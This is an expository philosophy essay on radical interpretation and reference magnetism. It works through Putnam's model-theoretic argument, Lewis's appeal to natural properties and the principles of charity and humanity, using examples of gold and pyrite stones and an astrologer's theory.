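# How naturalness lets an interpreter say that a speaker is wrong

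## What must an interpreter know before calling a speaker mistaken?

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a person means and believes without a dictionary or prior knowledge of their opinions. W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its modern form in the middle of the twentieth century, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed it. A good interpretation should show which of a speaker's statements are false, but an interpreter who may assign any meanings at all to the speaker's words can nearly always find meanings that make the speaker right. Drawing on a proposal by the philosopher G. H. Merrill, Lewis (1984) argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that some assignments of meaning are better than others whatever the speaker says. Other things equal, a word stands for things that objectively resemble one another, rather than for a miscellaneous collection that happens to match the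 speaker's usage. Philosophers now call this thesis reference magnetism. The problem it addresses also arises in practice. Learning from testimony, whether by a historian or by a statistical model trained on text, involves deciding which reports to reject, and that requires some view of what the reports mean.

### One assertion, two unknowns

When someone says "that stone is gold", their words depend on what they take the stone to be and on what they use "gold" to stand for. The listener observes neither. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, described a speaker's holding a sentence true as "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. A listener who knows only that the speaker accepts the sentence cannot yet tell what the speaker means by it or which belief it expresses, because many combinations of meaning and belief would explain the acceptance. If the listener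 knew the meaning, they could infer the belief, and if they knew the belief, they could infer a good deal about the meaning.

Davidson's example involves a ketch and a yawl, sailing boats that both carry a small second mast towards the stern but differ in exactly where it stands. A ketch sails by, and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast and so believe something false about the boat. But Davidson thought that if your companion has good eyes and a clear view, it is more plausible that the two of you use the word "yawl" a little differently, and that your companion has made no mistake about the mast. Both explanations account for the utterance, so an interpreter needs background knowledge to choose between them, about your companion's eyesight and about how the two of you have used words up to now.

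A radical interpreter starts without that background. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's version, in which a translator meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator can point at other things, ask "Gavagai?", and note whether the speaker assents or dissents. Quine allowed no further evidence. The translation "rabbit" fits all the answers, but so does "undetached rabbit part", since a rabbit never appears without its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not merely that the translator lacks evidence for it.

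Lewis allowed the interpreter more evidence and was less sceptical about the result. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, states Lewis's version of the problem using an ordinary man named Karl. The interpreter may know every physical fact about Karl, including his surroundings, his ancestry and what he would have done in other circumstances, and must derive from these what Karl believes and wants. The difficulty is to say how behaviour and surroundings settle belief and meaning, since the interpreter already knows how Karl behaves. Both Davidson and Lewis relied partly on charity, the rule that an interpreter should prefer readings on which the speaker is largely right (Davidson's emphasis) or reasonable (Lewis's).

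Quine's choice between translating a word as "rabbit" or "rabbit part" does not raise the question of error, because the speaker's answers are true on either translation. The question arises when two readings fit the same utterances but differ in whether they make those utterances true.

### Twenty stones

Suppose twenty stones lie in a row. Stones 1 to 9 are gold. Stones 10 and 11 are pyrite, a yellow, metallic-looking iron sulphide also called fool's gold. Stones 12 to 20 are granite. A speaker calls each of stones 1 to 10 "gold" and each of stones 11 to 20 "not gold". The interpreter has tested every stone and knows what it is made of. Which of the speaker's twenty assertions are false?

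Whether a speaker is mistaken depends on how the speaker's words are interpreted. An interpretation assigns things to the speaker's names and sets of things to the speaker's predicates, which determines which of the speaker's sentences are true. Lewis used the same simple picture, without the more elaborate machinery that a full theory of a natural language needs. In the example, the names are "stone 1", "stone 2" and so on, and are straightforward to interpret. The only predicate is "gold", so choosing an interpretation means choosing the extension of "gold", the set of things it applies to. The fit of an interpretation is how well it agrees with what the speaker says, measured here by how many of the speaker's assertions are true under it.

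| Reading of the speaker's word "gold" | Extension among the twenty stones | True assertions | False assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 1 to 9 | 19 | "Stone 10 is gold" |
| shiny and yellow | 1 to 11 | 19 | "Stone 11 is not gold" |
| gold or stone 10 | 1 to 10 | 20 | none |

Fit does not support the verdict most people would reach at once, that the speaker mistook a piece of pyrite for gold. "Gold or stone 10" fits better than "gold" does, and "shiny and yellow" fits exactly as well. The tie is as serious a problem as the better fit, because even an interpreter who knew that the speaker had made exactly one mistake could not tell which stone it concerned. On the "gold" interpretation the mistake concerns stone 10, but on the "shiny and yellow" interpretation the speaker was right about stone 10 and wrong about stone 11.

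Fit with a speaker's assertions is a weak guide to meaning. Twenty stones form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sets, counting the empty one. Exactly one of these agrees with all twenty assertions, and exactly twenty disagree with just one assertion, each differing from the perfect fit by a single stone. The set of gold stones is among those twenty. So is the set containing stones 1 to 10 and stone 17, a piece of granite, which fits as well as "gold" does even though nobody would propose it as the meaning of any word.

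Perfect fit also does not settle how the word applies to the next stone. "Shiny and yellow, except for stone 11" picks out stones 1 to 10 from the row, just as "gold or stone 10" does. If a new lump of pyrite is added at the end as stone 21, the word applies to it on the first reading but not on the second. The speaker's verdict on stone 21 would rule out one of these readings, but new variants would still be possible, with exceptions for stones the speaker has not yet seen.

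### What makes a property natural

The sets in this example look very unequal, because nine lumps of gold have something in common that nine lumps of gold and one particular lump of pyrite do not. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, tried to explain this difference, though his starting view makes it easy to overlook. For Lewis, any class of things is a property, however miscellaneous, and a thing has the property if it is a member of the class. "Gold or stone 10" therefore stands for a property, and so does a list of stones drawn from a hat.

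Properties in this sense are too plentiful to explain resemblance. Stones 1 and 2 are both gold, and they appear together in 262,144 of the million-odd sets. Stone 1, which is gold, and stone 20, which is granite, also appear together in 262,144 sets, as does every other pair. Lewis made the general point that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike each other.

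So Lewis singled out a small elite of properties, which he called natural. Things that share a natural property thereby resemble one another, and natural properties bear on what things can cause. Lewis drew on David Armstrong's theory of universals, which recognises only the universals needed to account for objective resemblance and causal power, and so includes none for "not golden" or "golden or wooden". Lewis allowed that a philosopher who rejects universals could instead treat the difference between natural and unnatural classes as a basic fact, or explain it through basic facts about resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, defenders of the distinction take it to be independent of human interests and practices, so a more natural property would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed. "Natural" in this sense does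 not mean "untouched by human beings". Lewis used the word "gerrymandered" for sets and properties at the other extreme, which someone has to put together item by item.

The standard example of an unnatural property is grue, which Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. If *t* is the start of 2030, an emerald in a museum today is grue, but an emerald that a miner first uncovers in 2031 is not. A blue sapphire first uncovered that same day is grue, like the museum emerald, so sharing the property does not make things alike.

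Whether the definition of "grue" is complicated depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before *t* and to green things not observed before *t*. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" complicated, because it applies to grue things observed before *t* and to bleen things not observed before *t*. Complexity can therefore measure naturalness only if something other than the speaker's habits fixes the starting vocabulary.

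Lewis measured naturalness from the perfectly natural properties. These are the fundamental properties that Lewis expected physicists to find, such as mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. Everything else is less natural, and the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from these properties, the less natural it is. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for a thoroughly miscellaneous class. Lewis ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Even grue things rank well above the many sets that can be described only by listing their members.

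Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, make the measure more explicit. One property is more natural than another if its simplest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is simpler than the other's. The definition may contain the usual logical words, but every other simple expression in it must stand for a perfectly natural property. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, which is not far from the vocabulary of physics. A definition of "gold or stone 10" has to repeat that, add an "or", and then give a description that only one lump of pyrite satisfies, without using its label. Dorr and Hawthorne also note that the measure need not be a bare count of symbols, and that an "or" might detract more from simplicity than an "and", which would make "gold or stone 10" even less natural. "Shiny and yellow" also ranks below "gold", since colour depends on how surfaces reflect light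 and how eyes respond to it. Whether it ranks above or below "gold or stone 10" is harder to say, because that depends on how long a full definition of "yellow" would be.

Theodore Sider objected to measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in fundamental terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that many everyday properties, including green and grue, may have only infinitely long definitions. Length would then rank them all equal, and the measure would fail where philosophers most want it. Most writers on the subject have still kept length and complexity as a rough guide. Other philosophers reject the whole ranking as a projection of human concerns onto the world. Sider's objection is less serious than this one for an interpreter, who can be confident that gold is more natural than "gold or stone 10" without a formula for how much more.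 Lewis took a thing's "eligibility", meaning how good a candidate it is to be what a word stands for, to depend on its naturalness. If the ranking were only a projection, its bearing on what words stand for would need another explanation.

### Slips, false beliefs and misused words

Even if "gold" does mean gold, several different kinds of error could lead the speaker to say "stone 10 is gold".

The speaker may have recognised the pyrite, meant to say "not gold", and left out the "not". This is a slip of the tongue, not a false belief. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* collects similar cases, such as "Lead the way and we'll precede". Hearers understand such remarks easily because the standard meaning would be absurd in the circumstances, and the similarity in sound leads them to the word the speaker needed. These cases threaten the distinction between what a speaker means on an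 occasion and what the words mean, because the intended meaning seems to replace the standard one. Davidson assumed that the distinction must survive, and argued that to preserve it philosophers have to stop equating the literal meaning of words with their conventional meaning. An interpreter who gave every utterance its dictionary meaning would attribute to people many strange beliefs that they do not hold.

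The speaker may instead have a false belief. The speaker uses "gold" for gold, but mistakes stone 10 for gold because of its colour. We would ordinarily attribute this error to the speaker in the example, and a chemical test would reveal it.

In the remaining case, the speaker misuses the word. Suppose stone 10 is a smooth pebble and stone 11 is a jagged lump. The speaker knows that both are pyrite but thinks English speakers call any smooth, shiny, yellow pebble "gold". The speaker could discover this mistake by checking a dictionary, but not by running a chemical test.

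A speaker who misuses a word may also have a false belief. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient who has had arthritis for years, knows many ordinary truths about it, and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge holds that the patient had a false belief as well as misusing a word. He then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and the same utterances, in a community where doctors and lexicographers also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. There the man uses the word correctly, and his thoughts are not about arthritis, although nothing inside him differs between the two situations. Sakai, in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, observes that such thought experiments rely on distinguishing incomplete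 understanding of a concept from both linguistic error and non-standard theorizing. A patient with a new theory of arthritis, for example, would not accept a correction based on a dictionary definition.

An interpreter needs to know something about other speakers before saying that someone has misused a language. To show this, Davidson imagined two people with unrelated languages who are alone together and have to learn to communicate. When one speaks, the other is the only hearer, so the idea of misusing the speaker's "language" does not apply. A castaway alone on an island can still mistake pyrite for gold, because false belief does not require a community.

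What makes a speaker retract a statement can help an interpreter tell the kinds of error apart, but the interpreter has to interpret the retraction too. Speakers usually take back a slip when they hear it repeated, whereas a chemical test corrects a false belief and a dictionary corrects a misuse. Suppose that a speaker calls stone 10 "gold" in the morning, sees the test results at noon, and from then on denies that it is "gold". This looks like the correction of a false belief. But if "gold" means "gold, or stone 10 before noon", a reading constructed like "grue", then both the morning's assertion and the afternoon's denial are true. Even if the speaker adds "I was wrong this morning", an interpreter with unlimited freedom can reinterpret "wrong" so that the speaker still made no mistake.

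So an interpreter can use retractions to identify mistakes only after setting such readings aside, and fit gives no reason to do that. Reading the speaker's word as "gold" makes one of the twenty assertions false, while reading it as "gold or stone 10" makes none false. The interpreter therefore needs a reason other than fit to prefer the reading on which the speaker is wrong.

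## Why can almost any set of assertions be made to come out true?

The speaker with the twenty stones made one mistake with a single predicate, and an interpreter could remove it by adding a lump of pyrite to the predicate's extension. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s that almost the same can be done for whole theories. If the only test of an interpretation is whether it makes what people say true, then nearly every theory has an interpretation that passes, including theories that everyone would call false. A theory's sentences share words, so a change that makes one sentence true may make another false, but Putnam argued that this makes almost no difference. Lewis accepted the reasoning and concluded that the test was wrong.

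### From one name to a whole vocabulary

Lewis built the test from a modest account of how a new name gets its bearer. For example, a detective announces that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The detective is partly guessing that one person did them all, and partly stipulating that "Jack the Ripper" is to name whoever did. The other words in the announcement already have meanings, and together they describe the person the new name will pick out. Philosophers call this account descriptivism, and Lewis defended it in this limited, or local, form. If nobody fits the description exactly, the name refers to whoever comes closest. If two imperfect candidates come equally close, it refers to both, which Lewis thought a mild and harmless indeterminacy. Several names can also be introduced together, as when the detective decides that Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher committed the murders jointly,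 and describes how the two were related.

On this account the detective can be wrong. Suppose the detective thinks that a left-handed butcher committed all the murders, when in fact a right-handed butcher did. "Jack the Ripper" names the right-handed butcher, because he comes closest to fitting the detective's theory. "Jack the Ripper was left-handed" is then false, because "left-handed" had a meaning before the detective started work and the theory can't change it.

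Local descriptivism explains new words by means of old ones, so it leaves open how the old ones came to stand for anything. What Lewis called global descriptivism extends the method to the entire vocabulary. On this view, the theory that introduces the words is the speakers' total theory, and the right interpretation is whichever one makes that theory true, or comes nearest to doing so. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, takes the total theory to consist of platitudes from every walk of life, the sentences that people find too obvious to question.

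The change of scale makes the detective's error impossible, because "left-handed" no longer has a prior meaning that could count against the theory. An interpreter now chooses the word's extension and the bearer of "Jack the Ripper" together, and can choose both to make what the detective says true.

### Matching a theory to the world

Lewis argues that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. Global descriptivism therefore leaves almost no room for error, because there is nearly always an interpretation that makes the total theory true. The only exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that are inconsistent, as a three-step proof shows.

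The first step is to take a model of the theory. A model is a collection of objects, of any kind, together with an interpretation that assigns those objects to the theory's words and makes all its sentences true. Every consistent theory has a model, because Lewis defines "consistent" as having one. If "consistent" instead means that no contradiction follows from the theory, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem gives the same result, at least for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every".

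The next step is to pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world. This is the only step that depends on what the world is like, and the world just has to contain enough things. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, chose a model with exactly as many objects as the world, so that "everything" would cover the whole world. If the world is finite, the theory must then be compatible with there being exactly that many things. Lewis asked only that the world be large enough, which suffices if an interpreter may let "everything" range over part of it.

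The last step is to carry the names and extensions across the matching. Button and Walsh (2015) call this the push-through construction in *Structure and Categoricity*. If π(a) is the partner of object a, then a name that stood for a in the model now stands for π(a). A predicate whose extension in the model was the set R now has the extension {π(a) : a ∈ R}. The extension of a word for a relation between two things is a set of ordered pairs, and each pair (a, b) becomes (π(a), π(b)).

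The theory is now true of the world. Take a simple sentence that applies a predicate to a name. It was true in the model if the named object a belonged to R, and it is true of the world if π(a) belongs to the new extension. These conditions always agree, because no object outside R shares a partner with an object inside it. Sentences built with "and" and "not" also keep their truth values, because those depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "some" and "every" keep theirs too, because these words now range over exactly the partners of the things they ranged over before.

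### An astrologer in a world of three things

Suppose the world contains only the planet Mars and two people, Ada and Ben. Ada is placid, Ben is hot-tempered, and Mars has no influence on either of them. An astrologer holds this theory:

1. Mars governs Ada.
2. Ada is hot-tempered.
3. A thing is hot-tempered if and only if a planet governs it.

On the ordinary reading all three sentences are false. The third fails because of Ben, who is hot-tempered without help from any planet.

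The theory is still consistent, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form a model of it. Let "Mars" stand for 1 and "Ada" for 2. Let "planet" apply only to 1, "hot-tempered" only to 2, and let "governs" relate only 1 to 2. All three sentences are then true of the numbers. Three numbers can be paired one-to-one with three things in six ways, and the table shows the results for two of them.

| Astrologer's word | Model | 1 to Mars, 2 to Ada, 3 to Ben | 1 to Ben, 2 to Mars, 3 to Ada |
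|---|---|---|---|
| "Mars" | 1 | the planet Mars | Ben |
| "Ada" | 2 | Ada | the planet Mars |
| "planet" | {1} | {the planet Mars} | {Ben} |
| "hot-tempered" | {2} | {Ada} | {the planet Mars} |
| "governs" | {(1, 2)} | {(the planet Mars, Ada)} | {(Ben, the planet Mars)} |

On the first matching, the names and the word "planet" keep their ordinary meanings, but "hot-tempered" applies only to Ada, and "governs" relates Mars to Ada and nothing else. The whole theory is then true, even though Ada is placid and Mars does nothing to her. The second matching gives every word an odd meaning and also makes the whole theory true, as do the other four.

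A small addition could bring the astrologer's theory under either of the two exceptions. If the astrologer added "There are nine planets", no interpretation could make the theory true in a world of three things. Adding "Ada is not hot-tempered" would make the theory contradict itself. Putnam thought that even a contradictory theory could be interpreted as true, because an interpreter who met speakers with a stable habit of contradicting themselves could reinterpret their logical words too. The proof holds the logical words fixed, and Lewis, following Robert Farrell, remarked that Putnam had no right to exempt them, since they need interpreting too.

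Neither exception covers the mistakes that people ordinarily make. Any infinite world is large enough for a theory in a first-order language of the usual kind, so a consistent speaker could describe the world falsely only by getting its size wrong. Lewis found this incredible in itself, since people had supposed that they could misdescribe the world in ways unrelated to how many things it contains.

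### A thousand extensions that fit perfectly

Readings that fit all twenty of the speaker's verdicts can still differ on the next stone. To fit them all, a reading must apply "gold" to stones 1 to 10 and not to stones 11 to 20. If the row continues with ten more stones, numbered 21 to 30, which nobody has tested and the speaker has said nothing about, each new stone can fall inside or outside the extension. So 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions agree with all twenty verdicts, and half of them include any given new stone. None of the 1,024 is the set of gold stones, whatever the new stones are made of, because they all include stone 10, which is pyrite.

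For any new stone, 512 of these extensions include it and 512 leave it out. If the speaker calls stone 21 "gold", the interpreter can discard the 512 extensions that leave it out, but 256 of the remaining 512 include stone 22 and 256 leave it out. However many verdicts the interpreter collects, they can't tell from them whether "gold" applies to the next stone. Allowing up to one false assertion among the first twenty doesn't help, because 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 extensions then qualify, and half of them include any given new stone.

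### Shuffling meanings leaves mistakes in place

Putnam also used one-to-one matching in a second argument, which Button (2013) distinguishes from the first in *The Limits of Realism*. Button calls the argument given so far an infallibilism argument. It concludes that a theory that meets certain conditions must have an interpretation that makes it true. The second, an indeterminacy argument, concludes that a theory with one such interpretation has many.

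The simplest indeterminacy argument is the permutation argument, in which an interpreter reassigns what words stand for without changing the truth value of any sentence. In Williams's example, the interpreter lets "Billy" name the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" name Billy, then adjusts every predicate to compensate. If Billy runs and the Taj Mahal does not, "runs" now applies to the Taj Mahal and not to Billy, and it applies to everything else as before. "Billy runs" is still true, because "Billy" now names the Taj Mahal and "runs" now applies to it. The changes to names and predicates cancel out in this way in every sentence. In Putnam's example, there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and an interpreter swaps the cats with the cherries.

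Shuffling what the words refer to doesn't remove the speaker's error. On the reading where "gold" means gold, the speaker is wrong only about stone 10, which is a lump of pyrite. A second reading swaps the ninth and tenth stones, so that "stone 9" names the pyrite, "stone 10" names the ninth lump of gold, and "gold" applies to the first eight lumps of gold and the pyrite. "Stone 9 is gold" is then true, because "gold" applies to the pyrite, and "Stone 10 is gold" is false, because "gold" doesn't apply to the ninth lump of gold. Nineteen assertions are still true, and the false one is still "Stone 10 is gold." The same result holds for every one of the roughly 2.4 billion billion ways of shuffling twenty stones.

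Both arguments carry extensions across a one-to-one matching, which never changes a sentence's truth value. The permutation argument starts from an interpretation on which some of the speaker's sentences may be false, and any that are false stay false. The infallibilism argument makes all the sentences true because it starts from a model in which they are already true. An interpreter who begins with the ordinary reading of the astrologer's theory can shuffle Mars, Ada and Ben in any way, and all three sentences will remain false. They become true only when the interpreter starts instead from the model on the numbers.

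The permutation argument threatens the idea that a word stands for one thing rather than another. *The Price of Inscrutability* traces the threat to the premise that only facts about whole sentences constrain what words stand for. Quine, Davidson, Putnam and Lewis all endorsed some form of this premise. Davidson was willing to accept the conclusion, but Williams finds it unacceptable. An interpreter who only wants to know which of a speaker's assertions to reject could accept it, since the same assertions come out false under every permuted reading. Free reassignment is far more damaging for such an interpreter because it leaves no assertions to reject.

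### From Russell's physics to Putnam's ideal theory

The mathematician Max Newman published the central idea half a century before Putnam. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that people can know the structure of the world beyond their own perceptions but nothing of its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, began by defining "structure". Two systems have the same structure if their members can be matched one to one so that members of one system are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever the people they represent are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although ink lines are nothing like acquaintance.

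Newman then pointed out that we learn very little about the world from being told that some relation or other gives it a certain structure. Russell defined a relation as just a set of pairs (or of longer sequences), so one can always list pairs that give a collection any structure its number of members allows. So if people know only the structure of the unperceived world, they know only how many things it contains. What the astrologer said came out true in the same way, with "governs" standing for a single listed pair.

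Newman considered the obvious defence that only "real" relations should count, and not "fictitious" ones that consist of a bare list. In reply, Newman described four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links the first to each of the other three. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces that structure and is more than a list, but it is obviously trivial. The defender therefore has to exclude trivial relations too and keep only important ones. Newman could see no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they hold between. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Lewis, who credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument in all but its mathematical detail, went on to defend a view very close to the one Newman thought absurd.

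Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that even the best theory humans could ever have might be false. He first presented the argument in full in a December 1976 address, developed it in a 1980 paper, and gave the version with cats and cherries in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. In the 1976 version, he supposes an ideal theory that is consistent, simple and elegant, and that predicts every observation correctly. By the construction already described, some interpretation makes this theory true. Putnam asked what could make that interpretation the wrong one, given that it fits everything the speakers observe and believe.

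In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) made sure that the interpretation does not depend on misapplying words for observable things. He fixed the correct application of every observational word to every observable thing, and required the ideal theory to agree. Wherever an object in the model corresponds to something observable, the interpreter replaces it with the observable thing itself. The observational words then apply correctly to everything people can observe, and the interpreter remains free to choose extensions for the rest of the vocabulary.

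A small change to the astrologer's theory shows how much freedom the interpreter still has. Suppose the theory says that Mars governs Ben, that Ben is hot-tempered, and that a thing is hot-tempered if and only if a planet governs it. Anyone can observe people's tempers, so "hot-tempered" must apply to Ben and to nothing else. The names and "planet" can keep their ordinary meanings. The interpreter can then make the theory true by taking "governs" to relate only Mars to Ben, even though Mars influences nobody. The astrologer avoids being wrong about planetary influence only because the interpreter is free to choose any extension for "governs".

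Putnam concluded that the idea that an ideal theory might be false seems to "collapse into unintelligibility". This was an objection to metaphysical realism, and Button stresses that Putnam never accepted that words lack determinate reference. Putnam proposed to explain understanding through verification, the conditions under which speakers are entitled to assert a sentence, so that the question of which interpretation is intended would not arise.

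### Lewis's use of the argument

Putnam's argument proves more than he officially claimed. Lewis noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal. It needs only a consistent theory and a large enough world, so if global descriptivism is correct, even a careless theory comes out true when those two conditions are met. The astrologer's original theory was not ideal, since it got Ada's temper wrong, but the construction still made it true.

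Lewis suggested one way Putnam might mean to confine the result to ideal theories. The detective could say that "Jack the Ripper" is to name whoever fits the theory that detectives would reach if they kept improving the present one forever. A global descriptivist could treat the whole vocabulary the same way. Present-day speakers could then be wrong wherever the ideal theory would contradict them, but the ideal theory itself still could not be false. To identify someone's mistakes with this version, an interpreter would also need to know the ideal theory.

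Lewis saw three possible responses to the argument: global descriptivism is false, an ideal theory cannot be false, or something is wrong with the whole way of framing the problem. He thought the second plainly incredible and found no reason to accept the third, so he took the argument to refute global descriptivism. Making the speakers' theory true may help fix reference, but it cannot do so alone.

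Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded*, takes the third option. Anyone who can use the English word "cat" can say that an interpretation of English is wrong if it doesn't assign cats to "cat". If every interpretation that makes a theory true has a defect of this kind, the theory is false, and showing this takes no metaphysics. Van Fraassen allows that this reply works only for one's own language. Anthropologists who study recordings of an unknown language cannot use it, because they don't already know what the words stand for. An interpreter of another person's speech is in much the same position. If the other person also speaks English, the interpreter can assume that they both mean the same thing by "gold", but this is an assumption about meaning that does not follow from fit.

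Lewis inferred that something besides fit must constrain reference, even if nobody could yet say what. When speakers are unlucky, this constraint must be able to rule out every interpretation that makes their theory true. Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers would look first to the causal chains from things in the world to the people who talk about them, but he chose naturalness. He rejected Putnam's reply that any such constraint would be just more theory to reinterpret.

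## Can charity, causation or convention make room for error without naturalness?

Lewis needed naturalness only if more familiar constraints on interpretation could not replace it. By 1984 philosophers had proposed that an interpreter should make speakers mostly right, or at least reasonable. They had also proposed that words stand for whatever causes people to use them, and that meaning rests on convention. Timothy Williamson later proposed that an interpreter should maximise what speakers know. Most of these proposals let an interpreter call some assertions false. But the reading "gold or stone 10" makes all twenty assertions true, and it is harder to find a proposal that favours "gold" over that reading without assuming that lumps of gold belong together and that stone 10 does not belong with them.

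### Agreement as the starting point

N. L. Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 as a rule for names. As Jackman explains in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003), the rule assigns a name to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. It leaves some room for error, since there may be no individual who fits every statement. If the rule is extended to predicates, though, it selects the interpretation "gold or stone 10" over "gold".

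Davidson's version is more elaborate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the interpreter first gives each sentence a truth condition that the interpreter believes holds just when the speaker accepts the sentence. The interpreter then adjusts these assignments for simplicity, for the likely effects of the speaker's upbringing, and for errors that common sense or science can explain. Davidson thought an interpreter has to begin with agreement because a belief gets its subject matter from the beliefs around it. Someone who disagreed with us about everything to do with gold would give us no reason to think they were talking about gold. Davidson (2001), in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, concluded that error can be local but never massive.

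One of Davidson's arguments for this conclusion involves an omniscient interpreter. Like the rest of us, this interpreter would have to agree broadly with any speaker it interprets, and whatever it agrees with is true. So most of what any interpretable speaker believes must be true. Bennett (1985), in *Critical Notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, accepted that the argument is valid but thought that it counted against its premise. Bennett thought a creature could intelligibly be wrong about most simple matters through bad luck and weak intellect, and that an omniscient observer could surely notice this.

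Davidson's claim about massive error, even if right, doesn't settle whether the speaker with the stones is wrong, because that speaker has made at most one mistake. Jackman distinguishes between requiring that most of a speaker's beliefs be true and requiring that as many as possible be true. Suppose a speaker has fifteen beliefs about Aristotle, and seven are true of one man and no more than six of anyone else. Under the second requirement, the beliefs are about that man, even though most of them are then false. In the case of the stones, the first requirement allows both "gold" and "gold or stone 10", along with thousands of other sets, and the second selects "gold or stone 10", so neither favours "gold".

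So if Davidson's method favours "gold", the adjustments must be the reason. Bennett quotes Davidson's advice to "accept intelligible error" once an interpretation has begun to take shape, and to allow for how likely different mistakes are. This is a good reason to prefer "gold" to "shiny and yellow", which fits equally well. Pyrite looks like gold, so it is easy to explain why someone might call stone 10 "gold". It is much harder to explain how someone with good eyesight, in daylight, could deny that stone 11 is shiny and yellow. But interpreting the word as "gold or stone 10" attributes no error to the speaker, so it leaves no mistake to explain.

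Simplicity looks more promising, but it favours interpreting "gold" as gold only when the interpreter's language already groups the nine lumps of gold together. Davidson wanted a theory of the speaker's whole language, in which a limited set of rules yields a truth condition for every sentence. In English, the rule that "gold" applies to gold is shorter than the rule that it applies to gold or stone 10. As with "grue" and "bleen", this comparison depends on the vocabulary in which the rules are written.

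Davidson also required an interpretation to be lawlike, which Bennett explains in terms of what would have happened in other circumstances. If snow had not been white, a German speaker would not have accepted "Schnee ist weiss". Now suppose stone 10 had been dull and grey. On the gerrymandered reading, "stone 10 is gold" would still have been true, because it would still have been stone 10, but the speaker would not have said it. This counts against "gold or stone 10", but an interpreter can replace that reading with "gold or convincing pyrite", where convincing pyrite is any pyrite that this speaker would take for gold. Stone 10 is convincing and stone 11 is not, so the new reading fits all twenty assertions, as well as what the speaker would have said about other lumps of pyrite. Hypothetical cases therefore rule out readings that simply list stones, but they allow readings that include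 whatever the speaker would mistake for gold.

Davidson might not have minded this. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* ends its discussion of charity by saying that no general principle or evidence can force us to say that other people differ from us in their beliefs rather than their concepts. On that view, an interpreter may reasonably say that the speaker is wrong about stone 10, but does not have to.

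### The errors anyone would make

Maximising truth can also produce the wrong reading in ordinary cases. Richard Grandy's example, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), is a guest who has just arrived at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of the guest is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, is a philosopher drinking a martini. Taking the remark to be about the man in the garden would make it true, but the guest doesn't know he is there. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are connected to each other and to the world much as our own are. As Byrne summarises the difference in *Interpretivism*, humanity maximises intelligibility while charity maximises truth.

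In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) kept the name "charity" for a principle close to Grandy's. He thought an interpreter should attribute to Karl even the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, a single method of learning from experience must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. A shared set of basic values must similarly account for his desires and ours. The match is only rough because upbringing can change how people reason and what they like. Lewis's examples were learning to beware of hasty generalisation and learning to like raw eel.

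On this principle, the "gold" reading is no longer uncharitable. The speaker has looked at stone 10 without testing it, and most people in that position would also have thought it was gold. An interpreter can attribute false beliefs of this kind quite freely. The principle is a large improvement on maximising truth, but it only removes an objection to "gold", because anybody in the speaker's place could also reasonably believe that stone 10 is either gold or stone 10.

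The two readings differ in how well they explain what the speaker does next. Suppose the speaker finds that stones 1 to 5 are soft enough to mark with a knife, expects everything else called "gold" to be soft as well, and offers a good price for it. If the word means gold, this is ordinary inductive reasoning and an ordinary desire. If it means gold or stone 10, the speaker has drawn a conclusion about a lump of pyrite from five lumps of gold, and wants a collection whose members share nothing that would explain the desire. Few people reason or choose like that, so the principle of humanity counts against the gerrymandered reading.

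However, it does so by relying on the interpreter's own habits of reasoning, which already group gold with gold. Lewis did not mention natural properties in 1974, but Elliott shows that by 1983 he had included naturalness among the principles of humanity, as a presumption against attributing, for example, the expectation that unexamined emeralds are grue. A defender of Grandy could object that this addition is unnecessary. If people sort things in similar ways, an interpreter can rely on that psychological fact, whether or not the sorting matches anything in nature. I find no easy refutation of this in Lewis's principles, and it is a stronger rival to naturalness than maximising truth is. But it provides no independent check on a habit of sorting that the speaker and the interpreter share.

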